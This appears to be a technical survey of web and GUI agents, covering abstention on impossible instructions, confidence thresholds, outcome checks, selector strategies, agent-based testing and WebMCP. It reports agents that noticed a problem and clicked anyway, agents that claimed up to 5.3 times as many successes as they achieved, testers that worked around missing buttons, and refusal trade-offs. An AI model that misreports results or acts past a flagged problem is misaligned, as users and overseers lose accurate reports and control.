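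| Model and setting | Possible instructions carried out | Impossible ones stopped | Impossible ones acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 1.1% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5, told to check | 76.2% | 48.4% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 11.5% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to check | 67.2% | 42.2% | 32.1% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84.2% | 0.2% | 82.6% |
| AgentCPM-GUI, told to check | 84.2% | 0.8% | 82.6% |
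| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 7.4% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, told to check | 76.6% | 36.6% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, told to check and steered | 76.4% | 71.4% | 25.6% |

The last column counts cases where the agent still performed the type of action the original instruction called for. AgentCPM-GUI, a model trained to operate apps, did best on instructions that could be carried out, but almost never stopped when given impossible ones. The prompt made hardly any difference, perhaps because the model's training rewarded it only for acting.

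Some agents mentioned the problem in their written reasoning and clicked anyway, so a program cannot rely on the model to stop when it notices something wrong. Huang and colleagues addressed this with steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally. They compared these numbers for possible and impossible instructions and found a pattern typical of the impossible ones. When that pattern appears, their program adds a second pattern that makes stopping more likely. Adding the second pattern every time lowered the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B's success on possible instructions from 70.8% to 46.2%. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a commercial model can normally influence it only through the prompt.

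The steered Qwen3-VL-32B also refused 86.2% of impossible requests in the refusal tasks of *VenusBench-GD* (2025), up from 12.8%. Results were much worse when the problem appeared only after several steps, for example when the target was missing from a page the agent had to open first. In a trial of 50 such tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B stopped correctly in 2% without help, 12% with the prompt, and 36% with both the prompt and steering.

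Abstaining too early is also a mistake. On layout B with the menu closed, no element mentions settings, but the agent should open the menu instead of giving up. *IGG* (2026) tests models on targets that they must first reveal, and in failed attempts the models often skipped the action that would have revealed the target. In one task, server names appeared only when the pointer was over their icons. One model kept scrolling, and two others kept clicking icons without revealing the names. A "none" answer is more trustworthy after the agent has looked in the likely menus and further down the page.

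### How many good steps does a refusal cost?

*MEGA-GUI* (2025) describes a choice between catching every impossible instruction and avoiding wrong refusals that frustrate the user. The right balance depends on how common impossible steps are. Suppose they make up one step in 100. The table above then implies the following for 10,000 steps:

| Model and check | Wrong actions avoided | Correct steps lost |
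|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, told to check | 39 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to check | 38 | 245 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, told to check and steered | 41 | 99 |

The losses are uncertain, because a difference of one or two percentage points in the original test may be partly chance. They also include steps that the model got wrong for reasons other than a refusal. But the calculation shows why even a small loss on ordinary steps can outweigh a large gain on rare ones. Losing six correct steps to avoid one wrong action is worthwhile if that action would delete a customer's data, but not if it would only open the wrong menu.

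Like errors, refusals add up over a long task. A check that refuses 3% of good steps would interrupt about 46% of 20-step tasks, since 1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46. The interruption may take a few seconds if a person is available to approve the step, but a task left to run overnight may still be unfinished in the morning.

### Measuring doubt by asking ten times

A program could prompt the model to rate its confidence, but these ratings often don't match its accuracy. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) instead had a model predict the target's position ten times, with a setting that lets its answers vary, and measured how widely the answers were scattered. This works with any model that gives varied answers, even if its internals are inaccessible.

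Suppose the step is "edit the work address" and the page has two "Edit" buttons. If six answers fall on one button and four on the other, the model is evidently unsure. The method divides the screen into small squares, groups neighbouring squares that received many answers into regions, and calculates

$$U = 0.6\left(1-\sum p_i^2\right) + 0.2\,H + 0.2\,A$$

*pᵢ* is the share of region *i*, so the first term is 0 when all answers fall in one region. *H* is the entropy, a measure of spread that reaches 1 when all regions have equal shares. *A* approaches 1 when the two largest shares are nearly equal. If each "Edit" button fits into one square, the three terms in the example are 0.48, 0.97 and 0.67, and *U* is about 0.62. If all ten answers fall on the same button, *U* is about 0.02.

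The program then needs a threshold above which it refuses to click. The researchers set this threshold using a calibration set of steps with known answers. The user chooses the largest acceptable share of errors among the accepted clicks. The method then looks for the highest threshold that keeps the share below this limit with 95% confidence, since a higher threshold means fewer refusals.

Strict limits on the error rate require many examples. If none of *n* accepted steps is wrong, the method gives 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). A developer would need 299 error-free accepted steps to certify a rate of at most 1%, or 59 for 5%.

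Wang and colleagues tested six small models on ScreenSpot-Pro, the pointing benchmark with professional software. The strictest limit they report would still allow up to 34% of accepted clicks to be wrong. GTA1 could not meet even a limit of 42%, because its wrong answers were often as consistent as its right ones. A randomly chosen wrong answer from GTA1 had a higher *U* than a randomly chosen right one only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For Holo1.5-7B, the figure was 75%.

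Asking the model the same question repeatedly shows whether its answers vary, so it helps with two identical buttons but not with a mistake the model makes every time. If a site has changed the meaning of "Archive", for example, the model may choose that link in all ten answers. *U* would then be about 0.02, and the program would click the wrong link.

Refusing is more useful if a person or another model can take over. When *U* was too high, the researchers passed the step to Gemini 3 Pro, a larger Google model. Holo1.5-7B alone found 52.4% of the targets and Gemini alone found 53.3%, but together they found 58.7% with the limit set at 34%. The combination did better because each model could find some targets that the other missed.

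These models are much less accurate than current ones. GPT-6 Astra finds 93.2% of the targets on the same benchmark, so a program that accepted every answer would be wrong only about 7% of the time. It is unknown whether repeating the question would identify most of those errors, because a more accurate model may also be more consistent when it is wrong.

The published proof of the guarantee covers a threshold fixed in advance, but the method tries every threshold and keeps the highest one that passes, which makes it more likely that a threshold passes by chance. The error rates in the tests still stayed below the limits. A more serious weakness is that the guarantee holds only if new steps resemble the calibration steps. A developer who calibrates the threshold on one version of a site has no guarantee after a redesign, when wrong matches may be more common.

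### Checking what the click did

After a click, the program can check whether the page shows the expected result. The simplest way is to ask the agent whether it succeeded, but its answer is unreliable. In StressWeb, the test in which some buttons required a double click, each agent had to declare a task done or failed, and Bai and colleagues compared these declarations with the actual results. Most models claimed more successes than they had achieved, even on the unchanged sites.

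The gap was widest when buttons required a double click. In that case, agents reported up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. At that ratio, at least 81% of the reported successes were false. Many of these failures were not wrong matches, but an agent that doesn't detect that a click had no effect may also fail to detect that a click affected the wrong thing.

Bai and colleagues obtained the actual results from scripts that ignored the agent's messages. After every action, the program saved the state of the DOM, and a script written for that task tested whether it met certain conditions, such as the right page being open or a field containing the right text. A program in everyday use can do something similar. For the page with two delivery addresses, the check could look like this:

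```
Step:              delete the work address
Page before:       "Home" and "Work" are listed
Expected after:    "Home" is listed, "Work" is not
```

The condition has to cover what should stay the same as well as what should change. If the program deletes the home address by mistake, the number of addresses still falls from two to one, so a check that only counts them would pass. A check that looks for each address by name would fail because the wrong one is missing, and the program would stop before the next step.

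Whoever writes such a check has to know the right outcome. Bai and colleagues designed their tasks first and then built the websites to fit them, so they knew which state each task should produce. A company can write similar conditions for its own product. An unfamiliar site has no such conditions, but a second language model can judge the page instead, though less reliably. In the study by Xue and colleagues, the best automatic judge agreed with people on about 86% of runs.

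A check after the click is too late if the program can't undo the action. It can detect that the home address was deleted by mistake, but it can't restore it. The program should therefore check deletions, payments and messages before the final click. Many sites show a confirmation box at that point, and the program can compare its text with the step. If the step is to delete the work address but the box is for deleting "Home", the program should cancel.

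### Showing the match to a person

A guidance tool such as PageGuide shows the user every match, with a hint about the expected result, before the user clicks. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, 94 students each did six tasks, with a three-minute limit per task. Two of the tasks involved following a procedure on a website, one with ordinary browser tools and one with PageGuide.

With the extension, 53% of participants reached the correct final page, compared with 23% without it. Among those who succeeded, the average time fell from 95.8 to 66.7 seconds with the extension. In a later questionnaire, 74% agreed that the guidance was correct and 77% that it made the task easier.

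The large improvement shows that help is valuable, but not that highlighting in particular is, because the comparison group had no assistant. A chatbot that gave written instructions might have produced some of the same improvement. The students were also probably more used to websites than many people who need guidance.

The paper's conclusion reports a 7.7% gain in completed navigation tasks, while the abstract and results section report a gain of 30 percentage points. For another function, which hides unwanted content, the conclusion reports a time saving of 50.8%, while the results section reports about 70%. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain the differences. The 30-point gain is better supported, because the results section also gives the two completion rates behind it, but the discrepancy makes the size of the benefit less certain.

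The questionnaire results suggest that people judge guidance leniently. If 74% of the students rated the guidance correct and 53% reached the right page, at least 21% rated it correct without reaching that page. Some may have received correct instructions but run out of time, while others may have followed a wrong highlight without realising it. The published results don't distinguish between these groups.

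In automatic tests, PageGuide highlighted the wrong passages often enough to matter. When it answers a question about a page, it highlights the passages that support its answer. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, 65% of the highlighted passages were correct with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 64% with Gemini 3 Flash. A passage counted as correct only if it matched one that human annotators had marked, so some of the others may also have been relevant. In guidance mode, PageGuide's success rate on Online-Mind2Web averaged 35% with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 30% for SeeAct.

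### When people approve an incomplete result

The clearest warning comes from a part of the same study that involved no navigation. PageGuide can hide content that a user doesn't want, such as advertisements. It lists the elements it proposes to hide, with a reason for each, and changes nothing until the user has reviewed the list and confirmed it. The students did one such task by hand and one with the extension:

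| | By hand | With PageGuide |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted elements correctly identified | 30% | 56% |
| Students who said they had completed the task | 28% | 83% |

With the extension, 83% of students believed they had finished, but on average only 56% of the unwanted elements had been identified. The two figures were close when students worked by hand. The 27-point gap is not an exact measure of overconfidence, because one figure counts students and the other counts elements. Still, many students seem to have accepted an incomplete list. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the figures more favourably, as a sign that people feel confident when they can check the result directly.

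A list shows the user what the program has found, but the user still has to search the page for what it has missed. In automatic tests, the better model found only 59% of the elements it should have hidden. Highlighting a single button has the same weakness, because it draws attention away from the other elements, one of which may be the right one.

The students judged their own success more accurately on guided tasks. With the extension, 59% said they had completed the task, and 53% had. A student who wants to change a password can see whether the password form has opened, but no message appears when three advertisements are still visible.

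### Leaving the choice to the user

A program can reduce the page to everything that might be relevant instead of pointing to one element. *Task Mode* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Sechayk and Pavel, 2025) describes a browser extension that does this. The user types a goal, such as finding a laptop under $500, and GPT-4o scores each piece of text on the page from 0 to 100 for relevance. Images and icons get scores too. The extension then colours the elements by score, fades the less relevant ones, or hides everything below a threshold that the user can change.

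Twelve people tried the extension: six sighted people and six blind people who use screen readers. The blind participants took an average of 102 seconds per task, down from 211 with their usual methods. A screen reader presents a page piece by piece, so removing irrelevant elements saves time. The sighted participants went from 107 to 84 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Eleven of the twelve wanted to use the extension in future.

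The researchers had filtered the pages for these tasks in advance. In a separate test on 20 popular websites, the extension took 10.7 seconds per page on average and cost about ten cents. The saving in everyday use would therefore be smaller. The researchers measured time and asked for ratings, but did not report how many of the participants' answers were correct.

Filtering avoids some harm from a wrong match, because the user still chooses what to click, but it can hide the element the user needs. One blind participant found the method "unnerving, because I know I'm missing on something". Four of the six compared the filtered page with the original and found the important content intact, and their trust grew with use. Others lowered the threshold to see what had disappeared. Some sighted participants preferred faded elements to hidden ones for the same reason.

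One sighted participant used the extension to confirm that a page lacked certain information, and felt sure of the result. That confidence is risky. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues acknowledge that the extension sometimes gave useful elements a low score, and a user who sees only the filtered page cannot tell whether an element was removed or never existed.

The sighted participants also tried a web agent that they could pause and correct. It took them 141 seconds per task, and they rated their satisfaction at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for Task Mode. One said it was hard to take over because it was unclear what the agent had done so far. To catch mistakes, a person therefore needs to see each step as it happens as well as be able to stop the program.

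### Would a newcomer notice a wrong highlight?

Neither study deliberately showed people wrong highlights, so neither directly measured how many would follow one. The earlier PageGuide experiment, in which people judged finished answers and tasks, comes closest. Even with the evidence marked on the page, participants misjudged almost a quarter of the cases.

How easily a person notices a wrong match depends on the element. Almost anyone will hesitate if the program highlights "Sign out" when the instruction is to open the account settings. But if the instruction is to take an order off the list and the program highlights "Archive", only someone who knows the new site will realise that the right button is "Hide". Newcomers ask for help because they don't know which button is right, so highlighting the program's choice often helps them catch only the obvious errors.

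Describing the expected result helps users catch a wrong match, even if they don't know the site. A user who reads that the order will disappear from the list, and then sees a page of old invoices, can tell that something is wrong. Because the user notices the error only after the step, this works for steps they can reverse. Before a payment or a deletion, the instruction would have to name the exact object and consequence, e.g. "This deletes your work address, 12 Mill Lane", so that the user can compare it with what they intended.

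Frequent confirmation may also make people less careful. At an element accuracy of 98%, a user would see 49 correct highlights for every wrong one, and many users would probably stop checking them closely. Nguyen and colleagues note that confirming every step slows down users who already know the procedure, and they plan to combine obvious steps into a single confirmation. This would give users fewer chances to notice a wrong match. A program could reduce that risk by still asking separately about steps that are hard to undo or for which the model gives different answers when run repeatedly.

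## When is a fixed selector still the better choice, and how are the two combined?

A fixed selector is often the better choice when a program repeats the same steps many times on a layout that changes slowly. The selector needs attention mainly when the page changes, whereas a model can make a new mistake on any run, so semantic matching needs checks on every run. Many tools combine the two, using selectors for routine cases and a model for the rest.

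### Speed, repeatability and audit

The browser looks up a selector in its own copy of the DOM, without sending anything over the network. Even Similo needs only about 4 milliseconds. GPT-4 took about two seconds per choice in 2023, which would add 40 seconds to a 20-step task. Task Mode needed 10.7 seconds per page in 2025, but it scored the whole page instead of choosing one element.

A selector also gives the same result every time on the same page, whereas a model may not, even when its temperature (the setting that controls how much its answers vary) is at its lowest. Chevrot, Vernotte and colleagues (2025), in *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?*, used a temperature of 0 and still warn of slight differences between responses. They also ran the same tests with three models, which reached different verdicts on some tests although their overall scores were close. A working routine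 can therefore fail after the provider replaces the model, even if the site has not changed.

An auditor can read a selector, compare it with last month's version and see who changed it. A model's choice can be audited only if the program saves the candidate list, the answer and the exact model version for every step. Chevrot and colleagues recorded each run in full and could find the step where it stopped. Such a record shows what the model chose, but the model's written reasons are less reliable evidence of why it made that choice, since some agents describe a problem in their reasoning and click anyway.

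### A cost example

The numbers in this example are made up, except for the cost of a repair. A company runs a 20-step task 1,000 times a day. If each step uses one model call at $0.002, the model costs $40 a day.

The alternative is a script with fixed selectors that breaks once a month. Kluge and Stocco put the cost of a repair at $133 for XPath locators, or 3.05 hours of a US test engineer's time at $43.50 an hour. Spread over 30 days, that is about $4.40 a day, roughly a ninth of what the model costs.

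If the same 1,000 runs are spread over 200 sites, with five runs a day on each, the model still costs $40 a day. But the company now needs 200 scripts, and if each breaks once a month, repairs cost about $890 a day.

The two methods cost the same when the number of daily runs on each site is

$$n = \frac{R}{d \cdot s \cdot c}$$

where *R* is the cost of a repair, *d* the number of days between breaks, *s* the number of steps and *c* the price of a model call. Here *n* is 133 / (30 × 20 × 0.002), or about 111. Above that number the script is cheaper.

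Both assumptions about repairs are probably too pessimistic. The 3.05 hours covers repairs to all 25 tests in the Italian case study, not one locator. Kluge and Stocco's figure for id-based locators is $26. Monthly breaks are also more frequent than the study by Zhang and colleagues suggests. In that study, 82% of long scripts on commercial sites failed after about six months, or one break every 3.5 months if breaks come at a constant rate.

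| Repair cost and time between breaks | One site, per day | 200 sites, per day | Daily runs per site at which both methods cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| $133, one month | $4.40 | $890 | 111 |
| $133, 3.5 months | $1.30 | $250 | 32 |
| $26, one month | $0.90 | $170 | 22 |
| $26, 3.5 months | $0.25 | $50 | 6 |

On one site, the script is far cheaper in every row. On 200 sites, the model is cheaper in every row, though only slightly in the last. At $0.02 per call, the model's cost would rise to $400 a day, and it would be cheaper only in the first row. Which option is cheaper therefore depends heavily on the number of runs per layout, and the total number of runs is a poor guide by itself.

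The example leaves out two costs. Somebody has to write the 200 scripts, which favours the model, but the model's failures also cost money. If 1% of the 1,000 runs fail and a person at the same hourly wage spends five minutes on each failure, that adds about $36 a day and nearly doubles the cost of using the model.

### Selector first, with a model as fallback

The simplest combination keeps the script and adds a model for the steps where a selector fails:

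1. The program stores a selector for each step, together with the step in words and the target's role and name.
2. It runs the selector. If exactly one element matches, and its role and name agree with the record, the program clicks it.
3. Otherwise it builds a candidate list and asks the model which element fits the step, with "none" as a possible answer.
4. If the model chooses an element, the program clicks it and reports the failed selector. If the answer is "none", the program stops, as an ordinary script would.

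In the one-site example, one broken selector would add a model call to each of the 1,000 runs, costing $2 a day until someone repairs it. The task keeps running in the meantime, so the company can fix the script during working hours.

The comparison in the second step matters because a fallback that waits for an error never starts when a selector returns the wrong element. Such a fallback would have missed the failure of the selector for Zoom's phone number, which returned the "Support" button after the redesign, whereas the comparison would have detected the different name and triggered a call to the model. A translated label would also trigger a call unnecessarily, but only one. The comparison does not help with the "View rates" links on the Skype page, which all had the same name, so for elements in a list the record should also include text from the same row.

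Kluge and Stocco offer a Selenium library that works on the same principle but uses an improved version of Similo instead of the model. It wraps an existing locator and searches for a similar element only if that locator fails. Some errors remained, such as when a "Log in" button had become styled text, or when a new "Sign up" button stood exactly where "Log in" used to be. A language model that receives only names and roles ignores position, but it might still mistake "Sign up" for "Log in", as GPT-4 did when it linked the two labels.

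### Model first, with the selector stored for reuse

On a site without a script, the program can start with the model and keep what it finds. For the step "delete the work address" on the made-up account page, the model chooses the button with the bin in the second row. The program then looks for a selector that matches only this button, and saves a record such as:

```
Step:      delete the address called {name}
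Site:      shop.example, English version
Selector:  //tr[td="{name}"]//button[@aria-label="Delete"]
Check:     {name} is no longer listed, all other addresses are
```

On the next run, the program fills in the name of the address, tries the selector and calls the model only if the selector fails. For 200 sites with 20 steps each, finding every element once takes 4,000 calls and costs $8. Even if the program had to find them all again every month, the cost would be about 27 cents a day, compared with $40 a day for calling the model at every step.

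How well this works depends on which selector is stored. If the program had stored the path to the second row, the next customer could lose the wrong address. Some steps should not have a stored selector. The answer to "Choose the cheapest desk lamp" can change when prices do, so the model has to read the list each time. The program can still store the selector for the search box that leads to the list.

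A stored mistake also repeats on every run. With an element accuracy of 98%, about 80 of the 4,000 stored selectors would point to a wrong element, causing 400 wrong clicks a day at five daily runs per site. A model that chose afresh at every step would make just as many on average (2% of 20,000 daily clicks), but the stored errors are confined to 80 selectors, and a person who corrects one removes that error permanently. It is therefore worth confirming the result of a click before storing its selector, and having a person review the selectors for payments and deletions.

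Old records can do harm after a redesign, as they did for two of the three agents that El Hattami and colleagues tested on GitLab. The third, SKILL.nb, avoided this by keeping each step in words beside the stored code, so the first line of the record above is worth keeping. Kluge and Stocco similarly suggest that Similo store element descriptions and update them as the site changes.

### A model that writes selectors from sample pages

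Programs that collect data from thousands of similar pages have the most to gain from asking a model only once. *XPath Agent* (Li, Wang and Luan, 2025) describes a system that takes three sample pages from a site and a question in plain words, and returns an XPath for all pages of that kind. This is wrapper induction, except that a model replaces the person who marks the examples.

The system works in two stages, so that a cheap model can do the reading and a stronger one the programming. First, it removes all attributes and all elements that are invisible or have no text, which shrinks a page to between 10% and 20% of its size on average. The cheaper model then extracts the wanted values, along with what Li and colleagues call cue texts, the words that announce a value. Suppose the wanted value is the price in this code:

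```html
<dt>Price:</dt>
<dd>$100.00</dd>
```

An XPath that looks for "$100.00" would fail on every product with another price. With the cue text "Price:", the second model can write an expression that finds the label and moves to its neighbour:

```
//dt[text()="Price:"]/following-sibling::dd[1]
```

In the second stage, the system returns to the original code, keeps the parts around the values and cue texts, and replaces the rest with dots. The stronger model receives all three shortened pages at once. It also receives an XPath that an ordinary algorithm built from the target up to the root, including ids and class names, because in early experiments the models' own expressions did not follow the page structure closely enough. The system then runs the model's XPath on the three pages and reports any missing or extra values to the model. The model can revise its answer in up to three rounds,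 and the system keeps the best version.

Li and colleagues used SWDE, a collection of pages from 90 websites in nine fields, and sampled 32 pages for each task:

| Model | Exactly the right set of values | Share of returned values that were right | Share of wanted values found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.1% | 80.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude 3.5 | 61.9% | 69.2% | 85.5% |
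| DeepSeek V2.5 | 57.9% | 67.6% | 80.2% |

Li and colleagues call the system production-ready, but even with GPT-4o about a quarter of the results were incomplete or contained something extra. A company would have to check each XPath on more than three pages before relying on it. Newer models would probably write better XPaths.

The paper is unfinished. Its error analysis is just the word "TODO", and the text names Claude 3.5 as the best model, although GPT-4o scores best on every measure except the share of wanted values found. The abstract claims lower token use than an earlier system, but the section comparing the two has no figures. The method is clear enough to reuse, but the percentages need confirmation. They were also measured on other pages of the same site at the same time, so they do not show how long the expressions keep working.

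### Semantic selectors beside ordinary ones

UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, includes semantic matching in its product. UiPath's *About Semantic selectors* describes a targeting method that stores a description of an element in words, such as "The button that submits the form", and matches it to the page using information from the DOM, not images. The method is part of Unified Target, a feature that can hold several ways of finding the same element, including ordinary selectors and image recognition.

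UiPath's semantic selector is by default the main fallback for ordinary selectors, but a developer can also make it the primary method. UiPath recommends it for interfaces that change often and for automations that must run on both a company's test system and its live one, where ids may differ. It advises against making it the primary method for static interfaces that ordinary selectors handle easily, where the model would add cost and variation for little benefit, and for tests that must verify a fixed path through the page's structure.

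UiPath rates the new method "high" for tolerance of change and ordinary selectors "low", but gives no measurements. It also promises in its documentation that an automation will still succeed if a button moves or its label changes. This helps when "Submit" becomes "Send", but if "Submit" becomes "Submit and pay", a program that still clicks the button does something its author never approved.

### When a repair hides a fault

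A test exists to find faults, so a failed step may be the result the tester needs. Suppose a test of the account page enters an address and clicks "Save address". A new release leaves this button out by mistake, so customers can no longer add an address, but the page still has a button called "Save for later". A script with a fixed locator stops and reports the missing button. With self-healing, the program may click "Save for later", find the word "Saved" on the next page and pass the test despite the fault.

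Smaller faults can go unnoticed in the same way. If a developer accidentally deletes the `aria-label` from the button with the bin icon, a role-and-name locator no longer finds it. A blind customer also has trouble finding it, because the screen reader now announces a button without a name. A program that recognises the bin in a screenshot and carries on would hide the fault that the locator revealed.

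More accurate matching cannot solve this, because the page alone does not show whether a change was intended. A renamed button may be deliberate or a mistake, and someone who knows what the release was supposed to change has to decide which. A test tool can help by reporting "passed with a repair" as a separate result and by waiting for approval before it stores the new locator. It can also restrict self-healing to the steps that lead to the function under test, such as logging in, and use fixed locators for the function itself and the final checks.

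### Agents as testers

Some companies now offer agents that carry out instructions written for human testers, without a test script. Chevrot and colleagues, most of whom work for the testing company Smartesting, measured how well such agents work on three web applications that anyone can install (a classified ads site, a discussion forum and an online shop). Four professional testers, each with more than five years of experience, wrote 62 test cases that a correct agent should pass. Each case lists actions and expected results, such as clicking "Send" and seeing a green message that the comment has been approved.

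Two of the researchers then turned some of these into 51 test cases that should fail because they required something the application did not have. In one, the tester has to click "Cancel" below a comment form that has no such button. A good agent stops at that step and reports the failure.

The researchers built two agents. SeeAct-ATA is the SeeAct web agent with a prompt rewritten for testing. PinATA has three parts. One tracks the test, another finds and operates the elements using numbered marks and coordinates, and the third compares a screenshot with the expected result. In the last column of the table, a reported failure counts as right only if the agent stopped at the correct step.

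| Agent and model | Tests that should fail: reported as failing | Tests that should pass: reported as passing | All tests: right verdict at the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct-ATA, GPT-4o | 48% | 59% | 40% |
| PinATA, GPT-4o | 88% | 57% | 61% |
| PinATA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 47% | 58% |
| PinATA, Gemini 2.0 Pro | 85% | 56% | 62% |

The abstract describes the 94% as specificity, the share of sound tests the agent passes, but the results and conclusion report it as sensitivity, the share of failing tests it catches. The difference matters because false alarms were PinATA's main weakness.

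False alarms would matter even more in everyday use than in this experiment, where almost half the tests were meant to fail. Suppose five tests in a suite of 100 should fail. PinATA with GPT-4o would catch four or five of them but also raise about 41 false alarms among the other 95. Only about one in ten reported failures would be real, so testers would soon stop reading the reports.

PinATA invented more faults than it missed, but missed faults are more dangerous. In one test case, it confirmed that the page showed its items in a grid, as required, when the page did not. The faults in the experiment were all missing features, so the results do not show how well the agents would notice other faults, such as a wrong total in a shopping basket.

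Chevrot and colleagues examined the 26 test cases in which PinATA disagreed with the human tester whichever model it used. Six failed because the agent lacked a necessary action, such as opening a second browser tab or the print menu. In another six, it could not operate a complicated control. For example, one text box offered suggestions only if the user typed a place name letter by letter, but the agent entered the whole name at once. Five cases involved elements the agent could not see properly, including pop-up windows missing from its screenshots. In four others, it checked the expected result incorrectly.

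The remaining five came from extra actions not in the instructions. A web agent that meets an obstacle is supposed to look for another way to the goal, but a tester has to follow the prescribed route and report the obstacle. The flexibility that helps an agent complete a purchase can therefore make it miss a fault. The three models are now old, and newer ones would probably raise fewer false alarms. But a better model may also be better at working around a missing button, so the instructions have to forbid workarounds.

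### Sites that declare their own controls

All these methods try to infer what a control does, but the site's owner already knows and can put that information in the page. The established way is to give the control a correct role and an accessible name, such as `aria-label="Delete address"` on the button with the bin icon. This helps locators, models and screen readers. It also helps guidance tools, because the name is attached to the element that the tool has to highlight.

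WebMCP is a proposal for going further. A page registers its functions as "tools" that an agent in the browser can call directly. As Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* explains, the website declares the purpose, so the agent does not have to infer it from a button or a field. In the notation of the unofficial guide *WebMCP*, a tool for the account page could look like this:

```js
document.modelContext.registerTool({
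  name: "delete-address",
  description: "Delete one of the user's saved delivery addresses",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { label: { type: "string" } },
    required: ["label"]
  },
  async execute({ label }) {
    await deleteAddress(label);
    return { content: [{ type: "text", text: `Deleted "${label}"` }] };
  }
});
```

The agent gets the list of tools from the browser, chooses "delete-address" and passes the label "Work". The browser then runs the page's own function in the user's session. The agent does not have to find a row or a button, so redesigning the page does not affect the task as long as the site's owner keeps the tool.

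Some semantic matching remains, because the model still has to choose a tool by its description. The developers of WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser, raise this as an objection in a comment quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, and add that nothing guarantees that a tool matches its description. They would prefer site owners to improve the page's HTML and its labels for assistive technology, which would help people as well as agents. Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, supports this view. The argument is strong for ordinary buttons and links, but a tool has a clearer advantage where one function takes many clicks, such as a search with ten filters.

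WebMCP is still an experiment in late 2026. Google and Microsoft lead the design, and the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group states in its draft that the specification is neither a W3C standard nor on the standards track. According to W3C minutes (2026), W3C's architecture group had discussed the proposal but not delivered its review by 20 August.

| Browser or agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Chrome | public trial since version 149 |
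| Edge | public trial since version 150 |
| Brave | experimental, in its built-in assistant |
| ChatGPT desktop app | supported |
| Firefox | position under discussion |
| Safari | opposed in June; position listed as under discussion in November |

Most of these entries come from the unofficial guide, where they were checked on 5 November. The trials let developers use the feature on live sites for a limited time. Chrome's *Intent to Experiment* lists version 156 as the last in the trial and estimates a general release in version 157. Microsoft's *WebMCP* gave 17 November as the end date for Edge. Search Engine Journal reports that in the ChatGPT app the feature required particular models and was not available to business and education workspaces. Safari's opposition is the largest obstacle to general use. According to Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext*, an overview of browser support,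 it is very unlikely that all major browsers will adopt WebMCP in its current form.

Even with full browser support, an agent could use WebMCP only on sites whose owners had written tools for it. Owners have to maintain those tools along with the visible page, and they can leave out any function or switch the feature off. A shop that earns money from advertisements and paid positions in its search results may not want agents to go straight to the cheapest product. A company can add the tools it needs to its own booking system, but if it automates 200 other companies' sites, it has to wait for each owner to add them.

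WebMCP is also a poor fit for tools that show a person where to click. Calling "delete-address" deletes the address, but the declaration above doesn't identify the button a user would press. The draft's supporters are exploring a second form of WebMCP that annotates the fields of ordinary HTML forms, which could make those fields easier to find. A guidance tool still depends on the names in the page to find links, menus and icons.
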